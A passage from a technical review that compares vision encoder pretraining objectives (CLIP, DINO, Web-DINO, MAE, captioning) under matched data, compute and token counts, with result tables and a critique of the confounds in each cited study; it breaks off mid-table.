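When trained on the same images, CLIP lost its lead on ImageNet and fell behind on flowers, so the official model's advantage there probably comes from its data or its longer training. Its lead on cars barely changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps with fine-grained recognition, which holds for cars and birds but not for flowers. Web captions may name the make of a car more often than the species of a flower, though nobody has checked this in the DataComp captions.

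In the second test, Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model using LLaVA-1.5, a standard recipe for building a model that answers questions about images. They ran the test with two language models, Vicuna-7B and the newer Qwen2-7B, on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets.

| Questions (% correct) | CLIP, Vicuna | DINO, Vicuna | CLIP, Qwen2 | DINO, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
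| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

The main result, CLIP's 7.5-point lead in reading, is based on two datasets. With Qwen2 the lead is only 3.8 points, but CLIP also leads by 3.9 points on general questions, where it had no such lead with Vicuna. The measured effect of the objective therefore depends on the language model attached to the encoder. The tie on documents and charts is also weak evidence of equality, because 33% on a multiple-choice test may not be far above guessing.

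The average score with Vicuna is weak evidence of the effect of language supervision. CLIP beat DINO by 0.7 points, but changing the form of the language supervision changed the score just as much. An encoder trained with SigLIP's sigmoid loss averaged 40.8, and one trained against a frozen, pretrained text encoder averaged 40.5.

Liu and colleagues also compared the encoders' vectors directly. For pictures of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separates written characters better, which fits the reading result. They argue that DINO is more sensitive to simple visual patterns such as grids and dots, but the similarities for those were 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

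Both methods used a learning rate of 0.001, and the paper doesn't describe tuning them separately or report the batch size or number of crops. Training on the same number of images also doesn't equalize compute, because DINO processes extra crops and runs a teacher. The training length was closer to DINO's usual one, since 20 epochs come to 200 million images, about half of what the original DINO processed and a sixty-fourth of what the original CLIP did.

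The paper reports one score per model, without repeated seeds or error bars. For the question-answering tests, the reported validation scores were also used to choose the best checkpoint. The 20-point gap on cars is far too large for the seed to explain. The 7.5-point gap in reading is probably real, although its size is uncertain, and the 0.6-point gap on ImageNet could easily be noise.

### Two billion images

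Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models and DINOv2-style models, called Web-DINO, on the same 2 billion images from the MetaCLIP collection. They trained both at five sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters, with a single pass over the images in each run. They then froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B and scored the result on 16 question-answering benchmarks in four equally weighted groups. The "reading" columns below cover text in photographs, documents and charts. The skills tested in the "vision-centric" columns include counting, judging depth and locating objects.

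| Parameters | Average, Web-DINO | Average, CLIP | Reading, Web-DINO | Reading, CLIP | Vision-centric, Web-DINO | Vision-centric, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| 2B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| 3B | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| 5B | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 59.8 | 54.8 |
| 7B | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

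CLIP's average levels off near 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO's keeps rising and passes it at 5 billion. The exact crossing point is unreliable because Web-DINO's lead at 5 billion is only 0.3 points. The five CLIP models scored between 11.8 and 20.1 on MathVista with no clear pattern, and that variation alone is enough to move the average by half a point. Web-DINO's steady rise of almost 5 points from the smallest model to the largest is much better evidence than the crossing point.

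CLIP and Web-DINO also had different strengths despite their equal averages. At 5 billion parameters, CLIP led by nearly 5 points on reading and Web-DINO led by 5 points on vision-centric questions, and the two gaps cancelled out.

Longer training narrowed the reading gap further. When the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO processed 8 billion images (about four passes over the dataset) instead of 2 billion, its reading score rose from 31.4 to 39.4 and its average from 53.9 to 55.2. Web-DINO had a higher average than CLIP models of the same size at every training length Fan and colleagues tested, and it had caught up with them on reading by 8 billion images. But the extra training hurt tasks that need local detail. Segmentation with a linear probe fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and depth estimation error rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Siméoni and colleagues had the same problem in the long training run that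 led to Gram anchoring.

CLIP may have stopped improving at 3 billion parameters because the larger models trained badly. Fan and colleagues took the published settings for the largest model of each method and used them at every size. CLIP's ImageNet probe accuracy fell from 84.8% at 3 billion parameters to 82.2% at 5 billion, while Web-DINO's rose slightly. Since the data didn't change, the drop suggests that the settings no longer suited the larger CLIP models. Fan and colleagues did rule out a small text encoder as the explanation, at least at 2 billion parameters, where enlarging it from 300 million parameters to 600 million or 1 billion didn't help.

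The batch sizes also differed, at 3,072 images for Web-DINO and 32,768 for CLIP, so over 2 billion images Web-DINO made about 650,000 weight updates and CLIP about 61,000. Each batch size suits its method, and CLIP would probably do worse with a batch of 3,072. The experiment therefore compares two whole training recipes on the same images, and the plateau is evidence about CLIP's standard recipe rather than about contrastive training in general.

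Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders to test whether the improvement with size was specific to self-distillation. They trained these models, called Web-MAE, on the same images at four sizes, and the average score rose from 49.2 at 1 billion parameters to 51.5 at 5 billion. They had to lower the learning rate and lengthen the warm-up because larger models tended to diverge. At every size, Web-MAE scored 2 to 4 points higher than Web-DINO on reading and lower on general questions. Training without language is therefore not a single condition, since two objectives that both lack captions differ on reading.

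*DAVE* (2025) builds on this result with an encoder for documents and web pages. Its first training stage is masked reconstruction, chosen because of the reading scores that Fan and colleagues reported. Training was less stable on these images because neighbouring patches of a document are often nearly identical, which causes MAE's usual normalisation of its targets to fail. Predicting raw pixel values instead solved the problem and allowed training on 20 million images.

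The ImageNet-1k runs kept the self-distillation method but replaced the web images with ImageNet. The average stayed between 46.0 and 46.4 as model size increased from 1 to 5 billion parameters. These models processed about 384 million images in total, a fifth as many as in the web runs, so both the dataset and the amount of training changed.

The official DINOv2 model has the same architecture as the 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO and processed about as many images, but its images came from the curated LVD-142M collection and its training ended with a high-resolution stage. It averaged 49.3 against Web-DINO's 49.0, and scored 21.4 against 23.3 in reading. At this size, web images added only about 2 points in reading. Going from 1 to 7 billion parameters on web images added another 8, while larger models trained on ImageNet gained almost nothing. The benefit of web images seems to depend on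 having a large enough model.

### Filtering for text

Fan and colleagues suspected that Web-DINO was learning to read from text in web images. To test this, they used SmolVLM2, a small vision-language model, to identify images containing readable text. A light filter kept all of these images, 50.3% of the total. A heavy filter kept only the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents. They then trained 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO models on each set. Each model saw 2 billion images, counting repeats, so training on the heavily filtered set took about 77 passes over roughly 26 million images.

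| Reading and chart score | All images | Images with text (50.3%) | Charts and documents (1.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO, 2B parameters | 26.8 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| CLIP, 2B parameters | 36.1 | not trained | not trained |

The top row isolates the effect of image content, since the objective, architecture and number of images processed stay the same. Better-chosen images raised the score by 13.6 points. In the left column, where the images are the same, CLIP leads by 9.3 points.

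The comparison that drew attention is between Web-DINO trained on charts and documents, which scored 40.4, and CLIP trained on all images, which scored 36.1. The two models differ in both data and objective. Web-DINO trails CLIP by 9.3 points when both are trained on all images, but training on better-suited images raises its score by 13.6 points, putting it 4.3 points ahead. This shows that an image-only model can beat a particular CLIP model on these benchmarks. It doesn't show which objective leads to better text reading when both models are trained on text-rich images, because Fan and colleagues trained no CLIP model on either filtered set, even in their supplementary experiments.

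The lead over CLIP also comes from the kinds of images the filter selected. The filtered model scored 47.5 to CLIP's 32.8 on chart questions and 32.0 to 26.0 on documents. The two models were level on text in ordinary photographs, and CLIP still led by 32.9 to 29.4 on OCRBench, a broader reading test.

Filtering also had drawbacks, especially for a smaller model. At 1 billion parameters, the heavy filter raised the reading score from 23.3 to 34.5 but lowered the score on general questions from 71.1 to 66.5, and the overall average barely changed. At 2 billion parameters, the score on general questions fell by only 2.1 points. The light filter looks better balanced, with a 2.6-point gain in the average, but about 1 point of that comes from MathVista, the erratic benchmark, where the score rose from 15.9 to 31.4.

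The closest substitute for the missing CLIP runs is an older study, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023). Lin, He and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion image-caption pairs from the web. They found text in 55% of the images, and in about three fifths of those the caption repeated at least one of the printed words. They then trained BLIP, a model that learns from image-caption pairs and can also answer questions, on different selections of 3 million pairs. The table gives its accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the images, and VQAv2, which mostly doesn't.

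| Training pairs | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.4 | 71.1 |
| No text in the image | 13.7 | 71.2 |
| Text in every image | 19.1 | 68.9 |
| Text in every image, but never repeated in the caption | 14.0 | 71.1 |
| Text in every image, making up at least 30% of the caption's words | 19.3 | 67.4 |

A small BLIP model, which was trained with captions, also scored 3.7 points higher when trained on images containing text than on a random selection. A CLIP trained on filtered MetaCLIP images would therefore probably have scored above 36.1, though we can't infer from a small BLIP model by how much.

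In the fourth row, where every image contained text but no caption repeated it, BLIP read no better than a model trained on images with almost no text. The selections also differ in other ways, such as caption length, so this isn't a perfect control. Still, it suggests that BLIP learned to read mainly from captions that repeated the words in the image, whereas Web-DINO improved without any transcription.

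### Captions as part of the objective or as extra data

Giving two models the same images equalises their data only if captions don't count as data. Liu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both measured

$$Y(\text{contrastive},\ \text{images and captions}) - Y(\text{self-distillation},\ \text{images})$$

and both terms inside the brackets change. A contrastive image-text loss can't run without captions, and DINO's loss has no place for them. Researchers can, however, change the captions while keeping the loss, or change the loss while keeping the captions.

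In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that CLIP has nearly the same loss as SimCLR, an older image-only method. The methods differ mainly in whether an image is matched to another altered copy of itself, as in SimCLR, or to its caption, as in CLIP. A caption can therefore be seen as an unusual kind of augmentation.

They gave both methods the same images, image augmentation and convolutional encoder (a ResNet-50), and tuned each method extensively. Some differences remained. For example, CLIP needs a separate text network and compares each image with half as many non-matching examples. The table gives average linear-probe accuracy on 12 other classification tasks after training on the same 100,000 Flickr photographs.

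| Method | What each image must match | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | An altered copy | 55.5 |
| CLIP | The title its owner gave it | 34.7 |
| CLIP | One caption written by a captioning model | 54.8 |
| CLIP | One of five such captions, drawn at random | 58.8 |

Better captions from a captioning model were enough to raise CLIP's score by 20 points, and whether CLIP beats SimCLR depends on the captions. The captioning model had learned from many other image-text pairs, so its captions added knowledge from outside the 100,000 photographs. This supports the idea that captions are data, because the loss and the images stayed the same.

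Whether captions helped also depended on the amount of data. They began to help at around 50,000 images on COCO, a set of photographs with careful human descriptions, and at about 500,000 on Flickr photographs with their original titles. SimCLR hardly improved with more images, and Santurkar and colleagues concluded that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. That was reasonable for SimCLR with at most 2 million images, but it doesn't hold for image-only training in general, since Web-DINO kept improving up to 8 billion images.

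Other studies give every method the same captions and change the loss, which still affects the results. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds a simple classification loss to CLIP and reports better results than plain CLIP in the same pretraining setup, both on zero-shot classification and retrieval and on purely visual tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation. The LeVLJEPA experiments also changed the loss on the same 92 million pairs, and the ranking of the methods depended on the test.

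Captions are best described as data that only some objectives can use. Someone deciding whether to collect captions can directly use the comparison from Liu and colleagues or from Fan and colleagues. Neither comparison is enough to support a claim about mechanism, such as "contrastive training produces text-reading heads", because the heads might come from the loss or from captions that transcribe words printed in the image. Separating these explanations would require a CLIP model trained on the same images with captions that omit the printed words.

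### How far scale reconciles the two readings

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because the studies trained at different scales. In Fan and colleagues' runs, CLIP's lead on reading and charts was 13 points at 1 billion parameters and 4 at 7 billion, and it disappeared with longer training. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters that processed 200 million images. This is far below the smallest of those runs, where captions should have a large advantage if the trend holds. Language supervision and image content both matter, but captions matter less for reading as image-only models grow and train for longer.

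The comparison between the studies is confounded because Liu and colleagues used the original DINO, while Fan and colleagues used DINOv2, which adds masked prediction. The studies also used different images, language models and benchmarks. Nobody has trained one method across the whole range.

Substituting scale for captions also takes many more parameters. On Fan and colleagues' benchmarks, with 224-pixel images, the 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 averaged 56.3. The best 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO, an image-only model about 17 times as large, averaged 55.2. This comparison isn't controlled, because SigLIP 2 trained on different data and about five times as many images.

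Scale has closed less of the gap for the meaning of written words. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested whether a picture of the word "horse" and a photograph of a horse have similar representations. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects and tested it on pictures of the objects' names, then did the reverse. In CLIP, the classifiers transferred in the last tenth of the layers. In the 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO and Web-MAE models released by Fan and colleagues, transfer stayed near chance in every layer, although both models could classify photographs and recognise words separately.

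Growing Web-DINO from 300 million to 2 billion parameters on the same images hardly changed this, and the text filters helped only modestly. Clear transfer appeared only in the 7-billion-parameter model, which had also processed four times as many images, so its size may not be the cause. The size of CLIP's advantage is also uncertain, because Karki and colleagues used the public MetaCLIP model, which processed about six times as many images as the 1-billion-parameter models they compared it with. They also cite Liu and colleagues as showing that text-rich data explains much of the reading gap, but that study did not vary the amount of text in its images.

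DINOv3 shows that image-only training can even teach a model to connect written names with the things they name. Gjølbye and colleagues compared the vectors of 200 written names with those of 1,000 ImageNet categories. DINOv3-H ranked the correct category first for more than half of the names, while Web-DINO-1B was at chance. They then trained ten image-only models further on captioned photographs that contained no visible text. In DINOv3-H, the share of words with a synonym among their ten nearest neighbours rose from about 2% to 11% when measured with four pictures per word, but the model became worse at matching countries with capitals. The other nine models barely changed. The effect of the same captions thus depended on what each model had already learned from images.

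## Matching training budget and model size

Fan and colleagues trained CLIP and Web-DINO on the same 2 billion images, but Web-DINO made about ten times as many optimiser updates. Experimenters can match training runs by epochs, images seen, optimiser updates, operations (the arithmetic that training requires) or final accuracy, and the choice can change their conclusions.

### Why one budget can't match everything

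The number of images seen is the number of updates times the batch size. The total number of operations is the number of images seen times the number of operations per image, which depends heavily on the method.

DINO by default cuts two large and eight small crops from every image, and Sunagad and colleagues note that the student processes all ten but the teacher only the large ones. In a ViT-B/16, a 224-pixel crop has 196 patches and a 96-pixel crop has 36. The student therefore processes 2 × 196 + 8 × 36 = 680 patches per image, and the teacher 392. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs about twice as much as the forward pass. If a forward pass costs one unit per patch, the student costs three units and the teacher one:

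$$\text{ten crops: } 3 \times 680 + 392 = 2432 \qquad\qquad \text{one crop: } 3 \times 196 = 588$$

So DINO uses about 4.1 times as much compute per image as a method that uses one large crop. This estimate ignores the projection heads and the extra compute for attention in longer sequences, but neither changes the argument. The table shows what happens when a one-crop method is matched to a DINO run of 100 epochs on a million images in batches of 1,000.

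| Run | Epochs | Images seen | Updates | Crops processed | Operations (DINO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ten crops | 100 | 100M | 100,000 | 1,000M | 1 |
| One crop, same epochs | 100 | 100M | 100,000 | 100M | 0.24 |
| One crop, same operations | 414 | 414M | 414,000 | 414M | 1 |
| One crop, same operations, larger batches | 414 | 414M | 100,000 | 414M | 1 |
| One crop, same number of crops | 1,000 | 1,000M | 1,000,000 | 1,000M | 2.4 |

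The methods use different numbers of operations per image, so they cannot match in both images seen and total operations. A larger batch for the method with fewer operations per image can equalise both updates and total operations, but the batch sizes then differ fourfold.

*iBOT* (2021) proposed "effective training epochs" as a compromise. This measure multiplies the number of epochs by a factor for the extra crops, which is 1 for methods that use one view and 2 for those that use two large ones. Counting crops by area gives a factor of about 3.5 for two large and eight small crops. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists ImageNet linear-probe accuracies of 78.2% for DINO after 400 epochs and 68.0% for MAE after 1,600. DINO's 400 epochs amount to about 1,400 effective ones, which is close to MAE's 1,600. MAE's encoder also skips the three quarters of patches that are hidden, so MAE probably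 used fewer operations despite its longer schedule.

Comparing runs by training time gives yet another result. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), the original DINO paper, a ViT-S/16 trained with only the two large crops reached 72.5% after 46 hours. Adding ten small crops increased the computation per image and raised memory use from 9.3 GB to 15.4 GB, but the model reached 74.6% in only 24 hours.

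Matching the number of operations is the best default for comparing how well objectives use a fixed computing budget. Matching the number of images suits questions about what models can learn from a dataset. Matching the number of updates is harder to justify, since the data and computation in one update can vary widely.

### Matching on final accuracy

An experimenter could instead stop training each model when it reaches the same ImageNet accuracy, but this can remove part of the effect under study. Suppose learning from captions gives a model more attention heads that respond to whole objects, and these heads raise its accuracy. If the experimenter stops training this model as soon as it matches a model trained without captions, the two may have the same number of these heads, which would hide the effect of the captions.

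Statisticians call accuracy a *mediator* here, because part of the objective's effect passes through it:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through accuracy} + \text{effect by other routes}$$

Matching models on accuracy removes the first term but doesn't cleanly isolate the second, because it pairs an early checkpoint of a fast-learning model with a late checkpoint of a slow-learning one.

The result also depends on how accuracy is measured. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (MAE, 2021) found that linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracy were largely uncorrelated, so models that match on one measure may differ on the other.

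Models with the same loss can still differ greatly in performance. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that process both images and text, one with an image encoder and one that feeds image patches straight into the language model. Both reached the same loss averaged over captions, plain text and mixed documents, but the model with the encoder scored 4.8 points higher on questions about images. The average loss did not reflect this difference, partly because the loss on plain text doesn't depend on images.

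Matching models on accuracy is still useful as a second analysis because it can show whether two equally accurate models work differently inside. However, this comparison does not measure the objective's whole effect.

### Four encoders trained with equal operations

Brown and colleagues also compared four pretraining objectives at equal compute. They used one architecture, a 27-layer vision transformer with 400 million parameters, and one source of images, the MetaCLIP collection. Each encoder trained for 1.54 × 10²¹ operations:

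- **MetaCLIP** used the CLIP loss.
- **WebSSL** used the DINOv2 loss, as Web-DINO did, and received no captions.
- **Cap** predicted each caption word by word.
- **CapPa** mixed this with predicting all of a caption's words at once from the image alone.

They fitted a linear probe to each frozen encoder, then connected the encoder to an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter language model and trained the two together. Encoder pretraining took 15% of the total budget of 1.04 × 10²² operations. They then tuned each model to follow instructions and averaged its scores on 16 question-answering benchmarks. The table also includes an encoder that started from random weights, and a second test with a 4-billion-parameter language model and a smaller total budget.

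| Encoder | ImageNet probe (%) | Question average, 1.7B | Reading and charts, 1.7B | Vision-centric, 1.7B | Question average, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | 73.0 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| WebSSL | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 | 48.1 |
| Cap | 72.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 | 46.6 |
| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 50.1 | not trained |
| No pretraining | not tested | 49.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 | 51.2 |

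WebSSL came last on ImageNet and first among the pretrained encoders on question answering, while MetaCLIP went from first to third. This is partly because the tests use different information. The ImageNet probe averages the 256 patch vectors and has to name the main object. The language model receives every patch vector separately (1,024 of them, because the question-answering tests use larger images) and has to answer questions about categories as well as counts, positions and depth. WebSSL's lead is largest on these vision-centric questions.

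The encoders also changed after the probe, because the remaining 85% of the budget went into training them jointly with the language model. The final scores therefore show how useful each encoder was as a starting point, and none was much more useful than random weights. The gap between the best and worst encoders fell from 11.5 points on ImageNet to 2.1 on question answering, and an encoder with no pretraining did about as well as WebSSL.

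A single benchmark accounts for much of the reversal. On CV-Bench-3D, which tests judgements about depth and distance, WebSSL scored 65.2 and MetaCLIP 48.3. That gap contributes 1.1 points of WebSSL's 1.8-point lead in the average. When Brown and colleagues doubled WebSSL's share of pretraining, its score on this benchmark fell to 49.8, so 65.2 looks like a lucky result. Without CV-Bench-3D, WebSSL would lead MetaCLIP by only 0.8 points. The order was the same with the larger language model, which gives the ranking some support, though both tests used the same pretrained encoders.

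ImageNet accuracy and question-answering performance can move in opposite directions even when the objective stays the same. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues pretrained MetaCLIP for progressively longer, then gave each version the same multimodal training. With longer pretraining, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, while the question-answering average fell from 43.2 to 41.6. (These probes probably scored higher than those in the table because they used the full ImageNet training set rather than 50 images per class.) The reversal between WebSSL and MetaCLIP may therefore be better evidence about ImageNet as a test than about the two objectives.

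### What still differed between the four encoders

Many other settings still differed when the number of operations was the same. The last two rows below are estimates. Brown and colleagues report that Cap processed 2 billion pairs and that MetaCLIP processes about 12% more with the same compute. The WebSSL figure is calculated in the same way as the crop example above.

| Setting | MetaCLIP | WebSSL | Cap and CapPa |
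|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32,768 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.00035 | 0.00025 |
| Warm-up (updates) | 2,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight decay | 0.2 | 0.04, rising to 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Crops per image | One large | Two large, eight small | One large |
| Images seen | About 2.2B | About 0.6B | 2B |
| Updates | About 68,000 | About 195,000 | About 244,000 |

Most of these differences are acceptable in a comparison of whole recipes, because the settings largely follow each method's usual practice. However, these differences mean that the results can't be attributed to the loss alone.

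The timing of the checkpoints is a more serious problem. Brown and colleagues took the encoders at 1.54 × 10²¹ operations but planned each learning-rate schedule for a run at least four times as long. Models usually improve noticeably when the learning rate falls at the end of training, and none of these encoders had reached that stage. The multimodal models, however, were evaluated after their learning rate had been lowered to 5% of its peak.

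All four encoders stopped training early, but this probably affected WebSSL most. Warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising to its peak, took up about half of WebSSL's updates, compared with 3% or 4% for the others. WebSSL's 61.5% on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about what self-distillation can do with this much compute.

The learning rate in the multimodal stage could also matter, because all the pretrained encoders used the same one. When the language model started from random weights, cutting MetaCLIP's rate to a tenth made almost no difference (43.1 against 43.2). But when Brown and colleagues started from a language model already trained on text, MetaCLIP's average ranged from 38.8 to 46.1 when only the encoder's rate changed. That range is more than three times the spread among the four objectives.

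The experiment is good evidence that, at this budget, separate pretraining adds little for a multimodal model trained from scratch. It is much weaker evidence of how the objectives rank. Freezing all four encoders during multimodal training would have tested the ranking better, but Brown and colleagues froze only MetaCLIP, which then averaged 45.5.

### Equal updates on video frames

In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (August 2026) instead gave every method the same number of training updates. They trained a ViT-B/16 with each method for 80,000 updates on Kinetics-700, a collection of videos of human actions. Image methods received single frames, and video methods received eight-frame clips.

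Besides DINOv2 and MAE, the study included JEPA, which predicts a learned representation of hidden regions instead of their pixels, and diffusion, which learns to remove noise from an image. MAE, JEPA and diffusion each had an image version and a video version. Englert and Dubbelman froze the trained models and fitted small task-specific heads. Lower scores are better on the depth task.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation | Depth error, NYUv2 | Camera rotation (%) | Point tracking |
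|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2 | 25.0 | 0.97 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| JEPA, images | 48.3 | 14.3 | 1.11 | 39.0 | 66.4 |
| MAE, images | 42.7 | 10.2 | 1.20 | 86.2 | 70.3 |
| JEPA, video | 39.8 | 6.8 | 1.23 | 83.8 | 64.9 |
| Diffusion, images | 25.0 | 3.7 | 1.26 | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| MAE, video | 23.6 | 4.4 | 1.21 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Diffusion, video | 17.4 | 2.8 | 1.26 | 88.6 | 69.7 |

DINOv2 came first and image JEPA second on all six image tests, which also included two more segmentation datasets and a second depth dataset. They had the two lowest scores on camera rotation, where the task is to estimate how far the camera turned between frames. MAE trained on single images scored almost twice as high as DINOv2. DINOv2's training on matched crops could teach it to ignore viewpoint, but this can't be the whole explanation, because image JEPA doesn't train on matched crops and scored even lower.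 Both methods predict learned representations instead of pixels, which may discard the fine positional detail that this task needs.

The abstract describes the compute budgets as matched, but according to the experiments section, operations and running time were not equalised. The runs took between 144 and 224 GPU-hours, so the highest figure was about 1.6 times the lowest. This difference could account for some of DINOv2's lead, but is unlikely to account for all 19.5 points of its lead over MAE on ImageNet.

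### Does a short budget penalise masked reconstruction?

MAE usually trains for a long time, and Englert and Dubbelman note that its linear-probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 epochs in the original paper. They therefore limit their claims to the 80,000-update budget.

It isn't obvious that this budget hurt MAE more than DINOv2, though. By the study's figures, 80,000 updates are 16% of MAE's original schedule and 13% of DINOv2's. DINOv2's schedule was therefore cut more, yet it performed better. This comparison is rough because the original models were larger and trained on other images. The budget would put MAE at a disadvantage if MAE was improving faster than DINOv2 when training stopped, but results from a single budget can't show whether it was.

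Evidence from large models favours masked reconstruction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained Pixio, a modified MAE with 5.4 billion parameters, for 1.3 million updates and 20 billion images seen. They then distilled it into a 631-million-parameter encoder and compared that with an 841-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder, also distilled from a larger model. With both encoders frozen, Pixio's depth error on NYUv2 was 0.268, against 0.320 for DINOv3 and 0.465 for the original MAE. Pixio also matched or beat DINOv3 on segmentation.

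The ranking on depth is therefore the reverse of the ranking on Kinetics. But Pixio also has a deeper decoder, larger masked blocks and more class tokens than MAE, and was trained on 2 billion web images instead of ImageNet. Yang and colleagues show that masked reconstruction can compete at large scale, but not how much of the improvement came from longer training. I would read the result differently if they had trained the unmodified MAE for as long on the same images.

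A direct test would train both methods for several lengths, with a complete run for each length, because stopping a long run early gives a worse model than a run planned to end there. For example, *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) evaluates an MAE after 641 epochs of a planned 1,600, when its learning rate was still about two thirds of its peak. The augmentation may also need retuning, since *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) found that longer training calls for stronger augmentation. Without retuning, a recipe tuned for 80,000 updates would be at a disadvantage in a run of 800,000.

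### When learning curves cross

Even a perfectly fair comparison at one budget can give the wrong ranking for another. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which adds a captioning loss to CLIP's contrastive one. They trained 15 model configurations of each on amounts of data from 1.28 million to 3 billion samples, and tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for every run. To the best results at each level of compute $C$, they fitted the curve

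$$\text{error}(C) = A\,(C + B)^{-\alpha} + E$$

$E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls, and $A$ and $B$ set the height and shape of the curve at small budgets. A method with a higher $A$ and a lower $E$ than another starts out worse and ends up better. Measuring both methods at one budget gives one point on each curve, which isn't enough to tell whether the curves cross.

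These curves did cross, with CLIP better at small budgets and MaMMUT overtaking it between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. The crossing appeared with three training datasets, on classification, retrieval and segmentation, and with two kinds of learning-rate schedule. This consistency makes the crossing far more convincing than the one between CLIP and Web-DINO as model size increased.

The curves predict the size of the lead less reliably. For ViT-L/14 models trained on 12.8 billion samples, they predicted ImageNet accuracies of 79.6% for CLIP and 82.0% for MaMMUT. The actual accuracies were 79.2% and 80.3%, so MaMMUT led by 1.1 points instead of 2.4, and its score fell below the predicted range of 81.5% to 82.6%. A likely reason is that these models were trained on each image about nine times, while the curves came from runs with little or no repetition. MaMMUT's run also used about 20% more operations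 than CLIP's for the same number of samples.

Model size can change the gap between objectives just as much. With ViT-B, MAE's published linear-probe accuracy is 8.7 points below that of MoCo v3, a contrastive method that uses only images (68.0% against 76.7%). With ViT-L, the gap is only 1.8 points (75.8% against 77.6%). Someone who tested only ViT-B would conclude that masked reconstruction is far behind, even though the two methods are close with ViT-L. Varying the size at a single budget isn't enough either, because larger models may need longer training before their advantage appears. A ranking meant to hold beyond one setting needs several sizes, each trained to completion at several budgets.

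## Patch size, extra tokens and distilled models

Two vision transformers with the same parameter count and training compute can still divide the same image into different numbers of patches or use different extra tokens. In some families, the smaller models were also distilled from a larger one.

### How many tokens an image becomes

The number of patch tokens depends on the image resolution and the patch width. The table leaves out class tokens and registers. A ViT-Base has 12 attention heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 156 components. The last column counts each component once per patch position.

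| Image width and patch width (px) | Patch tokens | Attention scores per head | Share of image per token | ViT-Base components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 and 16 | 196 | 38,416 | 0.51% | 30,576 |
| 224 and 14 | 256 | 65,536 | 0.39% | 39,936 |
| 518 and 14 | 1,369 | 1,874,161 | 0.07% | 213,564 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of attention scores grows 49-fold. Total compute grows much less, because most of a vision transformer's arithmetic treats each token separately. With $N$ tokens of width $D$, one layer needs roughly

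$$12ND^2 + 2N^2D$$

multiplications. The first term covers the weight matrices, and the second covers the attention scores and weighted averages. For a ViT-Base, where $D$ is 768, the bottom row costs about 8.7 times as much as the top one. A circuit graph that ignores position has 156 components in every row, which makes it easier to compare across models.

Changing the input resolution can equalise the patch token counts of models with different patch sizes. A patch-16 model at 256 pixels and a patch-14 model at 224 both produce 256 patch tokens, each covering the same share of the image. DINOv3 at its main training resolution therefore has as many patch tokens as CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels, although each DINOv3 token starts from a patch of 16×16 pixels and each CLIP token from 14×14.

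In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) connected four families of ImageNet-trained encoders to the same language model and kept the token count at 196. For encoders that shrink their feature maps in stages, they used the features from whichever stage had 196 tokens. Encoders that others had tuned for detection or segmentation produced between 256 and 4,150 tokens, and they did not treat those results as a matched comparison of architectures.

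### Changing the patch size alone

FlexiViT (2023) showed early on that a model's patch size need not be fixed. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) describes it as a single vision transformer trained over a range of patch sizes, which lets users trade accuracy against compute after training.

In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate supervised ViT-Base for each patch size, using the same 300-epoch recipe. The table rearranges their ImageNet accuracies by token count, with the patch width in brackets.

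| Tokens | 64-pixel images | 128-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.2% (16) | – |
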